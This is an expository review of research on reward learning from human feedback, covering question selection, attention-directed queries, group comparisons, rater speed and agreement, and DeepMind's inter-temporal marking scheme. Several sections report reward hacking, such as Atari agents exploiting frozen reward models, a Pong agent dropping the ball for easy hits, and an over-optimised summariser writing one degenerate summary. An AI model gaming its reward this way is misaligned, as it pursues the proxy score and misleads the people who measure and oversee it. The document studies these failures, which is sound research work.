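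The method behind this question is called volume removal. The robot's software keeps a large collection of candidate reward functions, each of which predicts how likely the user is to choose each option. When the user answers, a candidate loses weight according to how unlikely it had made that answer. The software chooses the question with the largest expected loss. Let $p_A$ be the predicted chance of choosing A, averaged over all the candidates, and $p_B$ the same for B. If the user chooses A, which happens with probability $p_A$, the candidates lose a share $1-p_A$ of their weight. The expected loss is therefore

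$$p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) = 1 - p_A^2 - p_B^2$$

which reaches its maximum of one half when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are equal.

Suppose A and B are the same clip. Every candidate predicts a fifty-fifty choice, so the expected loss is one half, which is the highest score any question can get. But the answer doesn't help distinguish between the candidates. Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of identical options. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a different one first.

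They propose choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, as in the calculation of information per hour, and $\omega$ is one candidate reward function. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew exactly what the user wanted. A good question has an answer that the user is sure of but the robot can't predict.

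The plate-carrying robot shows the difference. Suppose the user's satisfaction falls by 1 for every metre per second that the robot's speed differs from the one they prefer, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Question | Volume removal score | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
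| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Carry the plate or smash it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score, although the third is worth about a hundred times as much as the second. The last row shows that information gain doesn't simply favour easy questions. Everyone would give the same answer about smashing the plate, so there is no point in asking.

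The method can also account for the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's value, based for example on how long the question takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop asking when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its value.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks. It also led to far fewer wrong answers, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than choosing questions at random. Volume removal was therefore an unusually poor baseline for comparing wrong answers.

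The researchers then tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve taught a real Fetch robot with a single arm on a mobile base. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

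At the end of each simulation, participants watched two behaviours, each optimised for one of the learned rewards, and significantly preferred the one whose reward was learned using information gain (p < 0.05). This result matters most because it shows that easier questions led to behaviour people liked better. The study measured ease with a survey and didn't time the answers, so it supports claims about intuitive judgement more directly than claims about quick judgement.

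Information gain also depends on a model of what people find easy. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people are most predictable when one option is clearly better. Because raters are also predictable when a trick reliably fools them, the method can't identify questions that will mislead them, though it can identify ones that will confuse them.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues combine such questions with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). A demonstration shows many aspects of the desired behaviour at once, though imprecisely. They prove that the most efficient order is to collect demonstrations first and then use comparisons to settle the details. Comparisons can also correct demonstrations that differ from what people want. They cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

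### Telling people where to look

Two clips can differ clearly and still be hard to judge if they differ in many ways at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at a time. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop, but forget to keep it away from a person sitting nearby.

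They represent this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between clips A and B is

$$\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]$$

where $\phi_l$ is a feature, such as distance from the laptop, $w_l$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention they pay to it. If $\beta_l$ is zero, they choose as if the feature did not exist. Only the product of $\beta_l$ and $w_l$ affects the choice, so a standard reward model can't distinguish a feature that people overlooked from one they don't care about.

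The method has two parts. The first uses the person's demonstrations to identify which features they handled consistently and which they neglected, and a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task. The software keeps what it learned about the consistent features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. Merker and colleagues call this starting point the informed prior. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, questions chosen by information gain focus on them. In the second part, the robot tells the person which feature is still uncertain and asks them to concentrate on it.

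Twelve people tried the coffee task in four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without the explanation. The researchers told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Participants then saw three examples of good behaviour and answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. Because the researchers set the goals, they had a known standard for measuring accuracy.

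The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the comparisons easier with the explanation (p = 0.002) and reported a lower workload. Directing attention therefore improved both ease and accuracy, but the researchers had given the software the true list of neglected features. In ordinary use, the software would have to infer that list and would sometimes get it wrong.

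Participants showed no significant overall preference for the explanations. One preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

Simulations suggest that these participants had a point. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. If someone judges only by the distance from the laptop, their answers don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again once the robot has learned about the neglected feature, but they haven't tested this.

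The paper's largest gain, up to 30.8% over standard question selection, also comes from simulation and is due to the informed prior alone. It occurred after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Averaged over all the simulated set-ups, the gain was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

The researchers also compared their participants' workload with that of 12 people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Comparisons were far less physically demanding, with an average score of 3.8 against 31.7 for corrections. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, which was not a significant difference. Judging may be less demanding than demonstrating mainly because it takes less physical effort.

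### Comparing groups, and comparing against rating

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, however well the software selects the clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets people compare groups of clips, to get more information from each decision. The software sorts similar clips into clusters, and the user picks two groups and says which is better. Each choice then becomes several pairwise comparisons for training the reward model.

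Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes judging with this group interface and 21 with ordinary pairs. Their simple rule was to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, or the higher one if the two were roughly tied. The group interface produced 86.7% more comparisons on average, and 10.8% of them were wrong according to the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

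This is about twice as much information, measured in bits, in the same time. The gain is smaller than that, because the comparisons from one choice are not independent, and a mistaken choice makes many of them wrong at once. Policies trained with the group interface scored 1,043 on average, against 648 for the pairwise interface, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant. The 69.34% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from simulated users. Participants rated the pairwise interface as easier to use, and the participant who trained the best policy found the pairwise interface less mentally demanding.

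Kompatscher and colleagues also explain why obvious comparisons alone can train a robot poorly. Early in training, the robot mostly falls over. If people only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. People also need to make less obvious judgments, such as that crawling forward is better than lying still. The group interface lets them look for such cases.

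Both of these interfaces rely on comparison. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons against ratings from 1 to 10 and four other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections, on ten simulated tasks. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and they question the claim that comparisons are superior.

However, all the feedback was simulated. The software rated each clip by placing its true score in one of ten equal bands between the worst and best scores. It could add random noise, but it always had the full range of scores, like the students in the last row of the test-score table. Real raters who meet a new task are more like the students in the first row. Metz and colleagues show that good ratings can train a policy well, but the main reason to prefer comparisons is doubt about whether people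 can give good ratings.

### Features of an easy judgment

These experiments point to five features that make a judgment quick and reliable, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

- The options differ clearly. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people, who found such questions easier and preferred the behaviour that resulted.
- Only a few features matter at once. Merker and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on accuracy, since their participants worked towards known goals and did better when they knew which feature to watch.
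- The domain is familiar. The evidence comes from Kahneman and Klein's contrast between professions, and familiarity has to include feedback, since years of experience did little for stockbrokers. The test-score experiment by Hsee and colleagues suggests that a few reference points can partly make up for a lack of familiarity.
- The options share a starting point. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had 22 people choose between two actions for a simulated car at the same moment, such as slowing down or changing lanes to overtake. With the same traffic around the car, they only had to think about the action. The researchers' method needed about eight questions, and among people who cared most about speed, the car stayed within 8% of their preferred speed on average, against 11% and 15% for two other methods. But those methods also offered two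 actions from the same moment, so the study shows that the approach is workable without showing how much the shared start helps. Asking people to mark good and bad moments within a single episode, as DeepMind did in 2022, also keeps the surroundings fixed.
- The outcome is visible. Myers and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to compare movements of a many-jointed robot, and suggest using a simulator to show what each movement would do. They did not test this. The picture also has to show the outcome itself and not merely a sign of it, which is why OpenAI added depth lines to its grasping videos.

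## The four training projects cited for the claim

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites four earlier projects to support its claim about quick, intuitive judgments. Two trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games, and two trained language models. In the work on robots and games, raters took three to five seconds per judgment. The 2019 language-model project reports no times. In the 2020 project, raters probably averaged close to two minutes or longer, which makes it an odd citation for a claim about speed.

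### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues mostly chose tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to check the results. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They collected labels from people and also generated synthetic labels with software that always picked whichever of two clips had the higher hidden reward. Synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so comparing the results from the two kinds of label shows how much performance is lost by relying on human judgment.

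With 700 human comparisons per robot task, which took less than an hour, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were between 50% and 100% as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder and took 5,500 comparisons each, or about five hours of judging. On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Some of that shortfall may come from labelling mistakes. It may also come from differences in judgment between the contractors working on the same run, or from their uneven pace, which concentrated labels in narrow stretches of the training.

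The researchers guided the contractors' intuition with instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and a list of what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Judging took seconds partly because the researchers had already translated each goal into something a viewer could see in a second or two.

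In the best-known success with the robots, a task called Ant with a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues think this happened because the instructions told people to put standing upright first, which gave the agent a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well. Some of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

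In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the game's own score. The player earns points by passing other cars, and an agent that drives at random almost never passes one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Synthetic labels have the same weakness. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which the agent could build on. A different reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, did about as well using the game score alone, so the human labels were making up for poor exploration by the algorithm the researchers had used.

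The agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate, but they did not test this. Each of their human-label results comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic results average three or five. Training runs can vary considerably by chance, so one failed run cannot show that the raters were confused. The results for Ant and Enduro are weaker evidence than they appear for the same reason.

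### The backflip

The method's main purpose is to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The training took less than an hour, and OpenAI reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time.

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, with how hard its joints work and, slightly, with its backward speed. The resulting robot flipped, but less elegantly.

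The flip is a good example of a goal that is easy to recognise and hard to write down, but it is a weak measurement. The researchers made the 900 judgments themselves and also decided which flip was more elegant, and the two-hour figure comes from one attempt by one team. They also judged the other two new behaviours, a two-legged robot that ran on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in Enduro that kept level with the traffic (about 1,300). These examples show what people who know exactly what they want can teach in an hour or so, but they are weaker evidence of what hired raters can teach.

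### Clip length, and what the viewer can see

The clip length was a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but less per frame of video. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved almost no time. With longer clips, rating time rose roughly in line with clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which rating time rose this way.

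On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames, which did much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons. Quicker judging is therefore not always better, because below a certain length the rater still needs just as long to get oriented and sees less. Overly long clips also waste the rater's time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

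A clip of any length can also leave out something that matters. The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract points for large torques, which strain the joints. Viewers can't see torque, so the researchers removed these penalties beforehand. That was reasonable for an experiment on learning from what people see, but it means that human labels nearly matched a reward without the torque penalties. A real robot's owner would care about worn joints, and a reward model trained on videos would never learn to take that concern into account.

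The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object had the same problem, but nobody had spotted it in advance. The researchers kept the goal and added depth lines to the picture. That remedy carries over to real use, unlike removing from the goal whatever viewers can't see.

### Human labels against perfect ones

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) has the most detailed comparison of human and synthetic labels. The experiments used nine Atari games and clips of 1.7 seconds. At the paper's estimate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, the largest set of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. The agent also had recordings of an expert playing each game.

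Human labels did about as well as synthetic ones in most games. They did better only in Beamrider, and were clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes explain only part of this. The raters chose the wrong clip in 5% to 10% of cases, and when the researchers added mistakes to synthetic labels at about that rate, performance hardly dropped in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and a few wrong labels can outweigh the right ones.

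The larger problem was that raters consistently rewarded something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the agent for dying, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues had told the raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. A successful return may well be the only good thing visible in 1.7 seconds of Pong, so the raters were probably following their instructions.

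This is a systematic error that more labels can't fix, and it came from people who answered quickly and had little trouble with the question. It also makes the success on Enduro look less like a general advantage of human judgment. In both games, people rewarded signs of progress instead of the final result. That helped in Enduro, where getting closer to a car naturally leads to passing it, but hurt in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that the raters liked clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent often ended up repeating the same fruitless movement because that had earned the reward.

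### What demonstrations added

In Montezuma's Revenge and another exploration game, Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. The comparisons were synthetic, so the judgments were instant and never wrong. They failed because an untrained agent never scores in these games, so even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer one clip over another.

Demonstrations solved much of this by showing the agent where to go. They generally halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

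Comparisons improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. The clearest case is Pong, where the expert lost by eight points on average and agents trained with synthetic comparisons won by about 19. A rater who always loses at Pong can still see which player is doing better, and this advantage of judging over demonstrating motivated the method.

The project also tested Qbert again. With demonstrations and clips of the same length as before, it was not among the games where human labels did clearly worse. The reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, which gives some support to the suggestion about confusing clips. Over 1,000 steps, these errors mattered little, and the predicted reward followed the score well. Short clips therefore leave out some information in Qbert, but that alone doesn't stop an agent from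 learning the game. Since Ibarz and colleagues had also changed the learning algorithm, the failure in 2017 remains unexplained.

Even comparisons without mistakes reveal little about how much better one clip is than another. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent kept shooting enemies without learning to come up for air and deliver the divers it had rescued. It scored about 500, against 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues blame this partly on how they removed game-over signals, and partly on comparisons that failed to show how much more the rescue was worth.

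### Reward hacking without human error

The same researchers also ran the Atari experiment with frozen reward models, in which predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They took each frozen model from the best of several runs. Since they had only one run per set-up with human labels, these models must have learned from synthetic labels. The failures occurred because the new agents discovered behaviour that was absent from the reward models' training data, not because anyone had misjudged a clip.

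Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary dips of this kind as long as judgments kept arriving during training. Christiano and colleagues had found much the same in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the two sides hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever. A person would see the problem in such a clip at once, so a short judging time is an advantage here.

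### Judging the style of a text

In the first cited project on language, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model had to continue a short passage from a book with about a sentence of text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. Raters picked the best of four continuations, so that they had to read the passage only once to compare all four.

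This worked well with few labels. Raters preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's in 88% of cases for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For happy text, the researchers also trained a model on the output of a program that recognises positive product reviews, the nearest thing to a ready-made reward. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

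When choosing a happy continuation out of four, two raters agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even two of the paper's authors agreed only 62% of the time. These noisy labels still trained a good policy, which fits the theory that random errors mostly cancel.

### Why the summarisers learned to copy

The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and to summarise posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own summary, labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Raters now had to read a text of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then four summaries of up to 75 tokens each.

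After 60,000 labels, the summarization model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It chose the sentences fairly well, skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. But they slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the text.

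Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the raters' preference for copying. The instructions told raters to penalise made-up information and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found the copying model's accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. On this account, the raters were sensible to prefer accurate copying to fluent summaries that were often inaccurate.

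The other explanation is that raters took a shortcut. Checking whether a summary's words appear in the article is much faster than judging whether it covers what matters, so raters who mainly check for copying can get through a lot of summaries. Ziegler and colleagues say that some raters did this, but they don't report response times or estimate how many did, so it is unclear how much the shortcut contributed. They do conclude that the raters were evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

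The way they collected the labels made this hard to catch. Labels arrived continuously while the model trained, and the labelling company, Scale AI, had to deliver them quickly. By the time the company identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. Scale AI screened raters mainly with test questions on which several trusted raters agreed. These questions catch people who answer at random, but someone who takes the same shortcut as the trusted raters would pass.

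In this project, raters correctly gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write nothing else. This happened overnight while the researchers were asleep. They suggest giving raters a way to stop the training.

### The slower project

A year later, many of the same researchers tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), training models on Reddit posts and working with their raters very differently. They hired people for the long term, trained them on examples with immediate feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, but dropped raters who were too slow or who agreed with the researchers too rarely.

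Each judgment had several steps. The rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretation of each. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The rater then compared the two summaries with the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers collected these comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the work.

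"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports almost 65,000 comparisons and "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 hours, each comparison took 111 seconds on average. If it means 5,000, each took more than four and a half minutes. Even 111 seconds is at least 22 times as long as a comparison took in the work on robots and games.

The results were much better. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The figure was about 70% for the larger of the two models trained on human feedback, or 65% after a correction for length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. That larger model also copied no more from the post than the version trained only on imitation. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs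 in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the imitation-only version.

### Did slower judging make the difference?

The two projects used nearly the same number of labels, so that number can't explain why only one set of summarisers copied. But agreement changed a great deal. The table gives the figures for Reddit summaries. Raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the figures in brackets put agreement on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

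| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Researchers with each other | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| Raters with researchers | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Raters with each other | 46% (0.28) | 68.6% (0.37) |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, which suggests that the task had not become easier, but their raters agreed with them much more in the later year. Agreement with the researchers is a fair measure of accuracy here because Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that they themselves judged good.

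The order of the last two rows also helps show whether raters shared the researchers' standard. If they did and merely made random mistakes, they should agree more with the researchers, who make fewer mistakes, than with each other. That was the pattern in 2020. In 2019 raters agreed more with each other than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own, such as checking for copied words. The 2019 evidence is shaky, though, because the difference is within the range of chance and the main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives 46% instead of 38% for agreement between raters and researchers.

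Another comparison doesn't involve the trained models. In 2019, raters preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries copied from the post in this way did poorly. The judging seems to have changed, but the copied sentences also faced stronger competition in 2020, because the researchers had filtered out very short human summaries, many of them bad.

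Raters sometimes had good reason to prefer copied text. In 2020, carefully trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the official summary. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised and looked at 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 of them the official summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the raters had been reasonable.

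The 2019 project provides the strongest reason to doubt that better judging stopped the copying. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. Its judgments came from the same kind of raters and were collected in the same hurried way, but it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. Stiennon and colleagues started all their models with this imitation training. Their models were also larger, which probably helped them paraphrase without getting the facts wrong. In 2019, the version that copied less was accurate in only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries, and raters preferred the version that copied more 80% of the time.

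The starting point is enough to explain most of the drop in copying, and model size probably explains part of the gain in quality. Better judgments from the raters very likely contributed too, since a reward model can hardly learn the researchers' standard from people who don't share it. It's unclear whether the extra time itself mattered, because the 2020 raters also had clearer instructions, regular feedback and a procedure that made them read the summary before they could look for its words in the post.

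A majority vote of three trained raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can lead people to give in to each other. Discarding the less confident answers, or the raters who agreed least with the researchers, did not improve the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues therefore usually collected one label per comparison and used the time to label more comparisons, which is the right choice when the remaining errors are mostly random.

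### Where careful judging did not help

Although the raters judged slowly and under close supervision, a policy optimized too hard against the reward model still produced bad summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies, each allowed to move further from the imitation model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries people liked less. The most extreme policy wrote nearly the same summary for every post, in which somebody was stubbornly putting something off, and ended it with a misspelt plea for help. Anyone could reject such a summary in a second, but the reward model scored it highly because no rater had ever seen one like it. The same problem occurred with the frozen models in the Atari games.

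The reward model also favoured longer summaries more than the raters did. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Judging also became harder as the policy improved, so a task that is easy to judge at the start of training may not stay easy. Two raters agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger imitation model, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The second figure has a wide margin of error, but a drop is to be expected because two good summaries differ less in quality.

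### What the four projects support together

The four projects are good evidence that reward learning can work with judgments that take a few seconds, as they did in the robot tasks, most of the Atari games and probably the two style tasks. The projects are much weaker evidence that speed or ease caused the success, because none of them varied how quickly or easily people judged while keeping the task the same. Speed also isn't necessary, since the 2020 summary project trained a good policy from slow judgments.

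The tasks are hard to compare because those that were easy to judge were often also easy to learn. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that their style tasks needed few labels because language models can already recognise sentiment from very few examples. The labels may only have had to show the model which of its existing abilities to use, and a few might have been enough even if judging had been slow.

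Exploration matters at least as much. Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores they got without demonstrations to the 2017 scores. Both columns below come from synthetic labels, so the judgments were of equal quality, and the main difference is the reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels (2017) | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
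| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

With perfect judgments in both cases, Enduro went from complete failure to success, while the scores in Beamrider and Q\*bert fell by more than half. These scores therefore mostly reflect the algorithm rather than how easy people find each game to judge.

The number of labels is harder to separate from speed, because quick judgments make large numbers practical to collect. At two minutes each, the 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game would take about 183 hours instead of about five. In Pong, extra human labels improved the results considerably. Some of the benefit of quick judgments may therefore come from having more of them, in which case a developer with enough money could get that benefit from slow ones.

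The closest thing to a controlled comparison is within the 2019 project, where the same company supplied the raters and the researchers used the same model and method for style and for summaries. Training for style worked well with 5,000 labels, while training for summaries with 60,000 labels produced models that copied text from the source. Yet raters agreed with each other less about style (38%) than about summaries (46%). The style tasks differed in that raters agreed with the researchers at least as well as with each other, and a rater in a hurry had no obvious shortcut, since judging whether a sentence is happy takes little more than reading it.

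## Judging long interactions: the 2022 DeepMind experiment and live feedback

In the four cited projects, raters compared clips of the same game or robot, or pieces of writing with the same starting text. The interactions in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* were harder to compare. The agent shared a simulated house with a person who could ask it to do almost anything, such as put a tissue roll in the bath or count the chairs. Each interaction lasted five minutes and had its own room layout, tasks and conversation. It is hard to say whether a recording in which the agent built a wobbly tower is better than one in which it answered four questions well.

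The Interactive Agents Team had raters compare moments within a single recording. Someone who can't rank two whole interactions can often still tell whether the agent is closer to its goal than it was ten seconds ago. Two recordings soon diverge even if the house starts in the same state and the person tries to repeat the interaction, because the agent acts differently the second time and the person responds to that. With a real robot, someone would also have to put the room back as it was before the second attempt.

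### Marking progress and mistakes

Raters watched each recording from the agent's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and could move backwards and forwards with the mouse. They placed a positive mark where the agent completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom each earned a positive mark, while picking up something else or wandering into another room earned a negative one. Raters also marked what the agent said, giving positive marks for correct answers and for sensible questions, such as which of two balls the person meant.

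The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Some recordings showed two people, who mostly behaved well. In others, a second person took over whenever the agent failed, so the recording showed a mistake and then its correction.

A single mark probably takes little thought, but raters have to watch the recording to find where to put it. At normal speed, they would make one mark every 21 seconds, and watching every episode once would take about 30,000 hours. The paper doesn't report how long raters took, and they could skim, so the actual time may be much lower. Still, "naturally" and "intuitively" in the team's claim describe the task better than "quickly" does.

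### From marks to a reward

The reward model takes in all the images and dialogue up to time $t$ and outputs a single number, the utility $U(t)$, for how well things are going. It learns from pairs of time points in the same recording, an earlier one $t_1$ and a later one $t_2$. The loss for each pair depends on the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(U(t_2) - U(t_1))$, which pushes the later utility up.
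- If all the marks are negative, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(U(t_1) - U(t_2))$, which pushes the later utility down.
- If there are no marks, the loss is $C\,(U(t_2) - U(t_1))^2$, which keeps the utility level.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the software skips the pair.

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, and $C$ is a constant that sets how much the unmarked stretches count. The team calls this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it compares the same episode at two times.

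In the duck example, the person gives the instruction at time 0. The agent has picked up the duck by time 1, carried it across the room by time 2, and dropped it by time 3. The rater marked the pick-up as positive and the drop as negative.

| Pair of times | Marks between them | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | positive | $-\ln \sigma(U(1)-U(0))$ |
| 0 and 2 | positive | $-\ln \sigma(U(2)-U(0))$ |
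| 0 and 3 | positive and negative | skipped |
| 1 and 2 | none | $C\,(U(2)-U(1))^2$ |
| 1 and 3 | negative | $-\ln \sigma(U(1)-U(3))$ |
| 2 and 3 | negative | $-\ln \sigma(U(2)-U(3))$ |

If the utility starts at 0 everywhere, the total loss is 2.77. Training raises the utility at times 1 and 2 and lowers it equally at times 0 and 3. Once the four values are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the loss has fallen to 0.51.

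The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t)$$

In the example, this gives +2 for picking up the duck, 0 for carrying it and −2 for dropping it. The rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so an agent that picks up the duck and drops it gains nothing. With a fixed bonus for each pick-up, the agent could keep earning reward by repeatedly dropping the duck and picking it up again. Rewarding changes in utility doesn't fully prevent this kind of exploit, because the utility depends on the whole history and may differ between two moments when the room looks the same.

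The team also tried a more direct method. They had a network predict whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each moment, and used the predicted marks as the reward. Agents trained this way did better than imitation but significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility.

The reward model learned from artificial negative examples as well as those from raters' marks. For about a third of the episodes, the software made an artificial example by swapping in an instruction or an answer from a different episode.

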